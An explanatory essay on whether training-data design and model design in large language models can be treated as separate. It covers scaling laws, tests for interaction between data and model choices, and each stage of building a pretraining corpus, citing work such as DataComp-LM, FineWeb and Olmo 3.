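# Is training data design separate from model design in large language models?

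## What does it mean to call data design and model design separate?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Building one involves data design, which is choosing the text it learns from, and model design, which is choosing the network and the procedure that trains it. Different teams often make these two sets of decisions, and researchers disagree about whether one set can be made independently of the other.

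In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, Colin Raffel (2025) thinks many leading models come from semi-isolated teams, which he calls camps. The architecture camp treats the data as fixed and looks for better networks and training methods. The pretraining-data camp would be content with an ordinary network and expects progress to come from better text. Raffel asks whether development really splits up this way and answers "I think probably not". He supports this with open research questions, such as whether some training methods cope better with noisy text, but offers no measurements, so the essay raises the problem more than it settles it. It also doesn't define "separate", and the answer depends heavily on the definition.

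### How a language model is made

A large language model first trains on a pretraining corpus, a body of text that usually contains trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Data curation is everything people do to produce that corpus, including choosing, filtering, mixing and ordering text. One complete set of curation choices is called a data recipe, and it yields one dataset. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens.

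The architecture is the structure of the network's computation, set before training. Most current models are transformers, which can draw directly on earlier tokens when processing each token. Builders also choose the network's starting values, an optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network after each batch of text), and a learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments. Settings like these, which people or an automated search choose and the network does not learn, are called hyperparameters. The architecture and training settings together make up the model recipe.

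During pretraining, the network predicts each next token in the corpus, and the optimizer adjusts the network to make the correct token more probable. Post-training then uses example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning to turn the result into a model that can answer requests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger version was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens followed, on text rich in mathematics, code and reasoning, and then another 100 billion tokens to train the model to handle long documents. All of that took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. Post-training has its own datasets, but the dispute here concerns the pretraining corpus.

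### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

Researchers write N for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D for the number of tokens the network trains on. They use loss to measure how well a model predicts text, and a lower loss is better. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the correct token typically got a probability of about one in seven.

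Loss is a poor measure for comparing datasets. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that trains open models, notes that a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because the next token is easier to guess, but is not necessarily more capable. Changing the tokenizer also makes losses hard to compare, since it changes the units. Researchers who compare data recipes therefore use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks. MMLU, one of the most common, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

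Training cost follows from N and D. To process one token, the network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so about 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, arrived in this way at 6N operations per token, which gives the usual estimate of training compute:

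C ≈ 6ND

The European Commission (2025) offers the same approximation to companies that must estimate their training compute under the EU's AI Act. For the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, the approximation gives 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^12), or about 1.06 × 10^24 operations.

This formula doesn't depend on what the tokens are. Training on a trillion tokens that were all the word "the" would take as much compute as training on a trillion tokens of ordinary text, though *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) remarks that they would do a model no good.

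### The standard scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data or compute. Its practical use is to forecast an expensive training run from many cheap ones. The standard version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

E is the loss that remains at any scale because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by a network too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the loss added by training on too little text, and it shrinks as D grows. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69.

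Two of DeepMind's models illustrate the law. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.05 + 0.25 + 1.69, or about 1.99. Of the 0.30 that was avoidable, 0.25 came from too little data. Chinchilla used about the same compute but had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is about 1.94, and it beat Gopher across a large range of benchmarks.

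The law adds a term for the model to a term for the data, but this doesn't prove that the two are separate. N is only the model's size, and D is only the number of training tokens. The choices of architecture and text affect the law through its constants, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, researchers usually fit with the architecture and training data both held fixed. Even A and α, the constants in the model term, depend on both the model and the text. In the derivation that Hoffmann and colleagues give, A/N^α measures how far the best transformer of size N falls short of an ideal predictor of the text, and that shortfall depends on the text as well as on the transformer.

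*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) accounts crudely for the content of the data by replacing B/D^β with B/(D^β Q^γ), where Q is a quality score that equals 1 for the best data. Because Q appears only in the data term, higher-quality data lowers the predicted loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one, given the same number of tokens. The formula therefore assumes that the effect of data quality is independent of model size, and cannot be evidence that it is.

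Nor is the plus sign quite right for plain quantities. If size and amount of data really contributed separately, extra data would be worth the same to every size of model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on 404 combinations of model size and data amount. They found that raising both together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would predict. Their repair is one additional exponent, k:

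L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the standard law. Letting k vary cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3, with the clearest gains for models that were very large or very small relative to their data. The dependence is mild, though, and the standard law already predicted well in the middle of the range. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in another set of models.

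Data design depends more strongly on model design when text is repeated. The standard scaling law assumes that each token is used only once in training. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that larger models overfit faster when tokens are repeated, fitting the repeated passages at the expense of text in general. How often to repeat a good document is a curation decision, and the harm from repeating it depends on the size of the model.

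### Four tests of separateness

"Separate" can mean at least four things, and each calls for different evidence.

1. Working apart: two teams can design the data and the model without each other, and the result is no worse than if they had worked together.
2. Additivity: the gain from better data and the gain from a better model add up when a lab adopts both.
3. Stable ranking: the dataset that is best for one model is also best for another.
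4. No substitution: data cannot do the model's job, and the model cannot do the data's.

Additivity and stable ranking are easiest to see in a table. Suppose a lab has an old and a new version of both its data recipe and its model recipe. It trains a model with each of the four combinations and scores them on a benchmark out of 100. The numbers are invented, and the score with both changes is left blank for now.

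| | Old data recipe | New data recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Old model recipe | 40 | 46 |
| New model recipe | 43 | x |

The new data alone brings 6 points and the new model alone brings 3. If the gains add up, x is 49. An interaction is whatever part of the joint gain the two separate gains do not account for:

interaction = x − 46 − 43 + 40 = x − 49

If x is 52, the interaction is +3 and each change makes the other more valuable. If x is 47, the interaction is −2, perhaps because both changes fix some of the same weakness. The effects are not additive in either case, but the new data is still the better choice for both models. If x is 41, the new data is still better for the old model but worse than the old data for the new model (41 against 43), so the ranking of the datasets reverses. Two teams that had each tested their change with the other's old version would have reported gains of 6 and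 3 points. Combining the changes would then have given the lab a score of 41, when changing the data alone would have given it 46.

So the ranking of datasets can stay the same across models even when gains don't add up. If gains do add up exactly for every pairing of dataset and model, the gap between two datasets is the same under every model, so their order never changes.

Additivity also depends on the unit of measurement. A benchmark score near 100 has little room to rise, so joint gains will look small there for that reason alone. Researchers often prefer to express an improvement as a compute multiplier, which is how many times less compute a new recipe needs to match the old one's performance. Independent multipliers are multiplied together, so if better data cuts compute by a factor of two and a better architecture cuts it by a factor of three, the two together should cut it by a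 factor of six. The same training runs may pass the test for independence in one unit and fail it in another, which is a reason to put more weight on a flipped ranking than on a modest interaction.

Whether data and model teams can work apart without loss is harder to check, because some losses are never observed. Suppose a third dataset scores 39 with the old model and would score 55 with the new one. A data team that tests only on the old model would discard the dataset and never learn of the higher score. To rule out such cases, a lab would have to search over data and models jointly, which is too expensive to do thoroughly. Hugging Face advises changing one thing at a time, though it acknowledges that the components of a model recipe "often interact in nonlinear ways". Its architecture experiments hold the data fixed and its data experiments hold the architecture fixed, because it expects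 findings about architecture to carry over to other datasets. This is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, but it assumes that data and architecture are fairly separate and would reveal little if that assumption were wrong. Still, two teams need not stop working apart just because the ranking of datasets flips between models. It may be enough for the data team to know which model it is supplying and to test on something close to it.

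Substitution raises a different issue, which is whether data design and model design are two separate jobs at all. Any finite body of text is compatible with many generalisations, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of them over others. Architecture is one source of that bias. If the right examples can instil the same preference, part of what looks like model design could be done through data design.

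None of this is about whether a language model needs both. It plainly does: an untrained network outputs noise, and a corpus by itself predicts nothing. But two things can be indispensable and still allow separate design. A rectangle has no area without both a length and a width, and yet making it longer makes it larger whatever its width. (The gains in area do not add up, as it happens, though they do on a logarithmic scale.)

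Whether data and model interact is a separate question from which of them matters more. Hugging Face calls data curation "by far the most influential aspect" of training a language model, which could be true with or without an interaction. In the table above, if we start from the old data and the old model, the new data adds 6 points and the new model adds 3, whatever the value of x. That 2-to-1 ratio is specific to this example, since a bigger change to the architecture might have added 9 points.

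The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued, as *Diversity and its causes* recounts, that the share of variation credited to heredity or environment depends on which genotypes and environments are in the sample. The same caution applies to surveys of language models. Liu and colleagues described 92 open models by features of their architecture and data, which let them predict benchmark scores 3 to 28 percent better (in relative terms) than from size and token count alone. However, they included only transformers of one general type. A ranking of data against architecture based on that sample would hold for models that resemble one another, and it could change if the sample included very different designs.

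## How is a pretraining corpus made, and how much does each step matter?

Most of the text in a pretraining corpus comes from the web, and most of the web pages that curators start with never reach a model. Dolma 3, the corpus that the Allen Institute for AI built for Olmo 3, began as 252.6 billion web documents, and the final training mix used text from 3.15 billion of them. Ettinger and colleagues give the counts along the way:

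| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw pages from 2013 to 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After heuristic filters and language identification | 38.7 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion (8.1 trillion tokens) |
| In the training mix | 3.15 billion (4.5 trillion tokens) |

Academic papers, code and other sources brought the pool to 9.31 trillion tokens, and the team drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens from it.

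These counts show how much text each step removes, but not how much the step improves the model. To find that out, researchers have to train one model on text that has gone through the step and another on text that hasn't.

### Testing datasets with a fixed model

Published comparisons of datasets used to be hard to interpret because the models trained on them often also differed in architecture, compute or training settings. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) fixes everything except the data. It provides a pool of 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens, extracted from every page that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had collected before 2023. To test a curation method, researchers use it to select a dataset from the pool, train a standard transformer on that dataset with prescribed code and settings, and score the model on 53 tasks. The experiments come in five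 sizes, from 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens (about 26 GPU-hours) to 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion tokens (about 7,300 GPU-hours).

Their main measure, CORE, is an average score over 22 tasks that give fairly steady results even for small models. Random guessing would score 0, and a perfect score is 100.

Much of what follows comes from Li and colleagues because they ran 416 baseline experiments. Training takes so much compute that they varied only one step at a time and could not thoroughly measure how scores vary between repeated runs, so a difference of a few tenths of a point means little. They measured each gain with one model recipe, but when they repeated some comparisons with other architectures, settings and sizes, the datasets ranked in largely the same order.

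### Crawling

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own, but *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) points out that this takes a lot of money and expertise. Many corpora therefore start from Common Crawl, which has published snapshots of the web since 2007. Dolma 3 uses 104 of these snapshots.

A crawler's operators choose which sites to visit, how often to return, and whether to respect site owners' wishes. The Allen Institute ran its own crawler to collect academic PDFs. The crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories, identified itself to each site, followed sites' published rules for crawlers, and did not bypass paywalls. It found 238 million PDFs, of which 108 million passed the later filters.

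Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair because later filtering can't restore pages the crawler didn't download. Crawlers also collect private material. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. Ettinger and colleagues therefore used language models to identify each PDF's type and the personal information in it, and removed 4.9% of the PDFs remaining at that point.

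### Text extraction and language

A web page arrives as HTML, code that mixes the article with menus, advertisements and legal notices. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of every page, but that version keeps much of the clutter. Li and colleagues give the example of a short list of antiques markets from the *New York Times* of 1990, which appears in Common Crawl's text with a request to upgrade the browser, a login prompt and dozens of lines of site navigation.

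Li and colleagues compared Common Crawl's text with the output of two open-source extraction programs, resiliparse and trafilatura. They applied the same filters to all three versions and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the results. The model trained on Common Crawl's text scored 20.7 on CORE, against 24.1 with resiliparse and 24.5 with trafilatura. Few of the more elaborate steps later in the pipeline bring a gain this large. In a sample of 900,000 pages, Common Crawl's version averaged 2,824 tokens per page and resiliparse's 1,329, so a better extractor would have dropped more than half of the tokens in Common Crawl's version. Several older corpora used Common Crawl's text, which may partly explain their weaker results. Li and colleagues chose resiliparse for their own corpus because it does about as well as trafilatura and runs eight times as fast.

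An extractor can also remove too much. Trafilatura is the stricter of the two programs, and some of what it deletes, such as section titles and dates, may be useful. Extraction can also lose mathematical notation, so Dolma 3's mathematical web pages come from FineMath, a dataset whose makers reprocessed the pages to preserve the formulas.

Next, a small classifier estimates the language of each page. Dolma 3 keeps a page if the classifier's score for English is at least 0.65. This step removed only 2.4% of the original documents, but earlier filters had already removed almost four-fifths of them. *CuraWeb* (2026), a newer English corpus, sets the threshold at 0.5. A high threshold risks losing pages that mix languages, while a low one lets in more pages that the classifier has misjudged. The choice to keep only English matters more than the exact threshold, since it largely determines which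 languages the model will learn.

### Heuristic filters

Heuristic filters apply fixed rules to surface features of a page. Dolma 3's length rules removed the 40.4% of all documents that were too short or too long, and its rules about symbols removed another 22.1%, mostly pages with too few letters. Repetitive pages accounted for 12.5%. A blocklist of web addresses, aimed at spam and adult sites, removed 0.9%. These shares depend on the order of the filters, because a page that breaks two rules is counted only under the first. The whole stage cost about $11,300 in computing time, a tiny amount compared with the cost of training a model.

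Curators have usually found such rules by reading samples of pages. Penedo and colleagues looked for a more systematic method when they built FineWeb, Hugging Face's public web corpus. They began with the rules of C4, which was an older corpus, but models trained on it still did better on one benchmark. The C4 rule that helped most on its own deletes every line that doesn't end in punctuation, but it removes about 30% of tokens. Together, the other C4 rules helped more and removed only about 7%, so Penedo and colleagues adopted those instead.

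They then calculated more than 50 statistics, such as average line length, on one dataset known to be good and another known to be worse. Where pages with certain values were more common in the worse dataset, they set a threshold. This gave 16 candidate rules, which they tested by training models, and they kept three. One of the three removes a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, a much milder version of C4's rule. Together the three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

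A filtering rule that suits ordinary prose can remove other kinds of text, such as code. C4 discards any page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets are rare in prose but common in code. FineWeb adopted this rule. Penedo and colleagues warn that their corpus probably contains little code and advise users to add some from elsewhere. Whether a heuristic filter is good therefore depends partly on what data the curator plans to add later.

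### Deduplication

The web is full of copies, including mirror sites, reprinted articles and pages crawled many times. Copies waste compute and make a model more likely to memorise passages word for word. Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from each document's text and keeps one document per hash. In Dolma 3, this step removed 67% of the documents left after filtering.

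Near-copies, such as the same article under two different page headers, need another method, because comparing billions of pages pair by pair would take far too long. The usual choice is MinHash. In FineWeb it works as follows:

1. Cut each page into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity s of two pages is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either page.
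2. Use a hash function to turn every sequence into an effectively random number, and note the smallest number for each page. Every sequence in the two pages has the same chance of producing the overall minimum, so the two pages have the same smallest number with probability s.
3. Do this with 112 different hash functions, so that 112 numbers represent each page.
4. Divide the 112 numbers into 14 bands of 8. Two pages match if they agree on all 8 numbers in at least one band.

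The pages agree on all of a given band with probability s^8. They fail to agree on any of the 14 bands with probability (1 − s^8)^14, and so

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

Two pages with similarity 0.75 match in any one band with probability 0.75^8, or about 0.10. The probability that they match in none of the 14 bands is about 0.90^14, or 0.23, so they match in at least one with probability 0.77.

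The numbers of bands and of hashes per band determine how sharply the method separates similar pages from dissimilar ones. Dolma 3 uses 26 bands of 11. RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus made for the Falcon models, used 450 bands of 20. The same formula gives these chances of a match:

| Similarity | FineWeb (14 × 8) | Dolma 3 (26 × 11) | RefinedWeb (450 × 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 1% | under 0.1% |
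| 0.70 | 56% | 40% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 67% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 90% | 99.5% |

RefinedWeb's setting has the sharpest cut-off, but it needs 9,000 hashes per page where FineWeb needs 112. Ettinger and colleagues got more precision by checking the similarities within each group of likely copies that MinHash had found. They discarded false matches and kept the most recently crawled version of each page. Then they removed long passages that recur across otherwise different pages, which cut the remaining text by 14%.

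Thorough deduplication can make a corpus worse. Penedo and colleagues first ran MinHash across all 96 of their snapshots together, from newest to oldest, which reduced the corpus to 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on the result did hardly better than models trained on the text before deduplication. In one snapshot from 2013, deduplication had kept about a tenth of the text. A model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on the discarded text, which they had first deduplicated on its own. The likely reason is that pages worth keeping online tend to reappear in later snapshots, so the text unique to an old snapshot includes many advertisements and lists of keywords. When they deduplicated each snapshot separately, they kept 20 trillion tokens and the models improved.

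Ettinger and colleagues nevertheless deduplicated Dolma 3 across snapshots. They accept that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality and that deduplication discards it. They planned to remove almost all repetition first and later repeat the best pages on purpose.

The choice of algorithm seems to matter much less than the scope of the search. Li and colleagues compared a MinHash pipeline with a quite different method, and the resulting models scored within 0.2 CORE points of each other.

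Small experiments may not show the effects of deduplication. Penedo and colleagues simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document occurs 100 times. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document appeared only once, while in a sample of 1 trillion, most documents appeared several times. A data team that tests on short training runs could conclude that duplicates are harmless and then deliver a corpus whose duplicates harm a long run. The team therefore needs to know how many tokens the final model will train on, which is part of the plan for the model.

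### Quality filters

After deduplication, curators score the remaining pages for quality and keep the best. Li and colleagues compared seven ways of doing this. They applied each one to text that had already passed the heuristic filters, then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the results.

| Filter | CORE |
|---|---|
| None beyond the heuristic filters | 27.5 |
| Keep the pages that other sites link to most (PageRank) | 26.1 |
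| Remove pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier that reads a numerical summary of each page | 27.2 |
| Ask a language model whether the page is suitable | 28.6 |
| Keep pages that a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| Keep pages where that model ranks the correct words highly | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The best filter, fastText, was one of the simplest. It classifies a document by the words and pairs of adjacent words in it. Li and colleagues trained it on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web pages, then used it to score every page by its resemblance to the good examples. Three of the other filters did worse than no filter. Links from other sites, which are useful to search engines, did not help identify good training text.

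The result depends heavily on which examples the classifier learns to treat as good. In a larger experiment, with models of 6.9 billion parameters, Li and colleagues changed only the classifier's positive examples. Wikipedia articles gave a CORE score of 35.7, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to gave 34.7. A mix of Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, similar to the examples OpenAI used for GPT-3, gave 37.5. The best score, 41.0, came from an unusual mix of instructions with answers and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

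It isn't certain why this works. Clear explanations may be good material to learn from, but the filter may also be selecting pages that resemble the benchmarks, which consist largely of questions with answers. Li and colleagues ruled out a related worry, that such a filter leaves less to gain from later instruction tuning.

The proportion of pages kept also matters. Keeping the top 10% gave 41.0, the top 15% gave 39.8 and the top 20% gave 38.7. These models trained on 138 billion tokens, so even the strictest filter left plenty of text. A model that trains for much longer would run out of new text in the top 10%, and its builders would have to loosen the filter or repeat text. The best threshold therefore depends on the length of the training run.

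Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for identifying good training data. In this field "quality" has come to mean whatever raises a trained model's benchmark scores, and people can't reliably tell whether a page will do that by reading it.

A filter aimed at one kind of quality can reduce another, so its value depends on what the model is for. Penedo and colleagues made FineWeb-Edu by keeping only the pages that a classifier, trained on a language model's ratings, scored as educational. This cut the corpus from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. In models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on equal amounts of text, the filter raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. It also made the models better at predicting academic papers, but worse at predicting Reddit posts and ordinary web pages.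 The filter had removed much of the text about business, entertainment and travel.

### Mixing sources

Curators usually combine web pages with sources that have a good reputation, such as Wikipedia, books, academic papers and code. Li and colleagues tested this habit by replacing a third of each of four web datasets with such sources. (DCLM-Baseline is the dataset they had made with the fastText filter.)

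| Web dataset | CORE alone | CORE with other sources |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RedPajama's web pages | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The extra sources helped the three weaker datasets and hurt the strongest, DCLM-Baseline. Once a filter has selected good web pages, adding Wikipedia and books may only displace better text. The effect of one curation step therefore depends on the others, and a team that had tested mixing on C4 would have drawn the wrong conclusion for DCLM-Baseline. However, CORE contains little mathematics or programming, and Li and colleagues still added mathematics and code to train their final model.

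Dolma 3 has a more varied mix, and its makers chose the proportions by experiment. They divided the web pages and PDFs into 24 topics and the code into programming languages. Then they trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mix, and used the results to fit formulas that predict the score on each task from the proportions. They searched for the mix with the best predicted average. Because some sources arrived late, they kept the proportions they had already found fixed and searched only over those of the new sources.

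For web pages, the method greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software. Models of 1 billion parameters trained on the new mix predicted correct answers better on 41 of 54 tasks than models trained on the natural proportions, and slightly worse on the other 13. The best mix also depended on the goal. When the team optimised separately for mathematics, code and general questions, each mix did best on its own target, and all three mixes beat the natural proportions on every target.

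The final mix looks like this, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Average copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.8 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Scientific papers with original formulas | 21 billion | 51 billion | 2.4 |
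| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.7 |

### Repeating the best text

The DataComp-LM recipe keeps the top 10% of pages by quality and discards the rest. Ettinger and colleagues instead varied how often a page appeared according to its quality. They sorted the pages on each topic into 20 levels of quality, discarded the lowest 40%, and included better pages more often. The best 5% could appear up to seven times.

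They compared graded repetition with simple cut-offs in models of 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, adjusting the data to imitate the repetition of a much longer run. They measured bits per byte, a form of loss calculated on the correct answers to benchmark questions, so lower is better. On mathematics questions, the best simple cut-off scored 0.843 and graded repetition scored 0.740. The figures were 0.880 and 0.719 on code, and 1.031 and 1.000 on general questions.

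These gains are large, but Ettinger and colleagues validated their repetition scheme on models of 1 billion parameters, then used the same corpus for models of 7 and 32 billion. Lovelace and colleagues found that repeated text harms larger models more, so a limit of seven copies may suit the small model better than the larger ones.

### Order, and a final phase on better data

Curators also decide when a model sees each kind of text. Olmo 3's second training phase, midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens. About 28% of them are selected web text, mathematics and code make up roughly a fifth each, and most of the rest is question-and-answer text, worked reasoning, instructions and academic PDFs. Much of it is synthetic.

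Developers save high-quality data for the end of training partly because it is scarce. A billion excellent tokens would make up only about 0.02% of a 6-trillion-token corpus, but they make up 1% of the midtraining mix. The learning rate also falls to zero during this phase, so the data schedule and the training schedule have to be coordinated.

Because the final phase of training is short, experiments on it need little compute. To test a new source, the team took a partly trained model and continued its training on 5 billion tokens from that source plus 5 billion tokens of web text. For comparison, they continued the same model on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, they considered 25 sources in 80 such runs. Sources that did well went into full trials of the whole mix. Between the first and fifth round of full trials, the average score rose from 49.7 to 53.1 and the mathematics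 score from 47.4 to 57.1.

The experiments also showed trade-offs. A mix heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 on mathematics and 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science. A mix without those subjects scored 27.5 on mathematics and 78.1 on the multiple-choice questions. The final mix scored 57.3 and 77.4, slightly below the better result on each. All these comparisons change what is in the final phase, so they don't show how much the order alone contributes.

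Small formatting details can have drastic effects. In one test, the instruction data contained the markers that chat systems use to separate speakers. These markers had not appeared in the base model's training data. After midtraining, the model's answers included the markers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 49.4 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could not parse the answers. When ordinary words replaced the markers, the score was 46.0. The team removed both the markers and the chat format.

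A finding from one phase may not hold in the next. The topic proportions that helped in the main phase did not help in midtraining, so the team dropped them for that phase.

### Removing test questions

Benchmark questions circulate on the web and in public datasets, and a model that has trained on them may score well from memory. Curators therefore search the corpus for text that overlaps with the tests and remove it, a step called decontamination. They have to decide how close a match must be, because requiring too close a match leaves reworded questions in the corpus, and accepting too loose a match removes unrelated text.

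Li and colleagues removed passages from DCLM-Baseline that contained an MMLU question with at least one of its answer options, and did the same for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 on HellaSwag, so leaked questions probably don't explain the dataset's success on these two tests.

Ettinger and colleagues focused on the midtraining data because earlier research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. They found whole test sets in widely used public datasets. Removing them substantially lowered scores on some benchmarks, including DROP, a reading test for which they had deleted more than 60,000 training examples. Part of such a drop may come from losing legitimate practice material, since they also removed the benchmarks' training questions. Scores on other benchmarks didn't change, and the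 score on GSM8K rose even though all of it had leaked into the data, perhaps because the leaked copies had a different format from the test. An early version of the team's search tool also missed one benchmark entirely because of a processing error.

### What the whole pipeline achieved, and what has changed since

For their final test, Li and colleagues combined DCLM-Baseline, which has 3.8 trillion tokens, with code and mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens in total, and it scored 63.7% on MMLU. The best earlier model of that size with public training data, MAP-Neo, had reached 57.1% with 4.5 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66.2% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

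That comparison also reflects differences in training, since the final model had a special last phase and the rival models used other recipes. The fixed-recipe experiments give cleaner evidence of the effect of data. With 276 billion training tokens, the same model scored 50.8% on MMLU when trained on DCLM-Baseline and 37.3% when trained on FineWeb-Edu, a difference of 13.5 points due to data alone.

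Even this figure depends on how the models are tested. Li and colleagues took the letter to which a model gave the highest probability as its answer. When they used other software that compares the probabilities of the full answers, the same two models scored about the same. The first method separates strong models better, and the second is more informative for weak ones. Some of the 13.5 points may therefore reflect how soon a model learns to handle multiple-choice letters.

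Later corpora have kept most of this pipeline and worked on its weak points. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline were poor at mathematics and code. Dolma 3 addresses that with more specialised sources and a long midtraining phase, and it replaces the single quality cut-off with a scale that repeats better documents more often. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scores 61.9 on mathematics, against 49.3 for Marin, which is the same size and also has public data. Qwen 2.5, whose training data is not public, scores 64.7 on mathematics and has a larger lead in code, with 48.3 against Olmo 3's 39.7. These models differ in their recipes as well as their data, so we can't attribute the gaps to the corpora alone.

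Work in 2026 has moved towards treating the steps together. *CuraWeb* follows the extraction methods of DataComp-LM and FineWeb but balances quality, redundancy and diversity jointly. It removes exact copies before most other filtering, cutting the corpus from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. *UltraX* (2026) edits documents with small programs, so that a good page with some bad lines can be saved. At the start of the pipeline, *ReScraper* (2026) merges extraction with cleaning, and *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) reconsiders what to crawl.

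Researchers still disagree about how aggressively to filter pretraining data. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) follows FineWeb's heuristic filtering and deduplication but omits quality filtering to preserve the diversity of the web. Public sources can't show how aggressively the developers of the strongest commercial models filter because, as Penedo and colleagues note, companies often treat their curation methods as trade secrets.

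## Who makes the data decisions?

Companies that train language models rarely make every data decision themselves. Other organisations make many of these decisions first, often without a particular model in mind. Teams inside the company make the rest, and some members of those teams also work on the neural network.

### Organisations outside the labs

The Common Crawl Foundation, a small American nonprofit, usually makes the first selection, because it decides which pages enter the archive that most public corpora start from. In the Mozilla report *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Stefan Baack (2024) found that at least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 had trained on filtered versions of that archive. According to Baack, the foundation prioritizes web domains that are well connected to others by links. This is sensible for a general archive, but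 Li and colleagues found that links did not help in picking good training text, so a crawler built only for language models might well visit different pages.

Other groups turn raw pages into corpora that anyone can use. EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer collective, released the Pile in 2020. The group combined 22 sources to make the corpus and trained its own models on it. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also build both corpora and models. Raffel was the lead author of the project that produced both the C4 corpus and the T5 model.

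Once a corpus is public, the people who design a model may have had no part in designing its training data. Anyone can download FineWeb and use it to train a model that FineWeb's creators never considered. Some firms, such as DatologyAI, sell data curation to other companies. In 2025, Arcee AI trained a model called AFM-4.5B on data that DatologyAI had curated.

Data contractors such as Scale AI and Surge AI hire people to write and grade examples, mostly for post-training. Anthropic, for example, has advertised for a *Data Operations Manager* to manage such vendors for work on safety, tool use and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. Contractors therefore probably influence the pretraining corpus much less than they influence a model's later behaviour.

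### Data teams inside the labs

The leading companies publish little about how they organise pretraining, but their job postings describe the teams in some detail.

Anthropic's Data Ingestion team runs its web crawler. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Data Ingestion* role includes building the crawler and running experiments on text extraction and crawling strategies. Another team, Tokens, is responsible for the pretraining data. According to Anthropic's *Research Manager, Tokens*, the team's work includes evaluating new sources, optimising the data mix and studying scaling laws for data. A third team is responsible for tokenizers, and Anthropic's *Machine Learning Systems Engineer, Research Tools* describes that team as a bridge between pretraining and fine-tuning.

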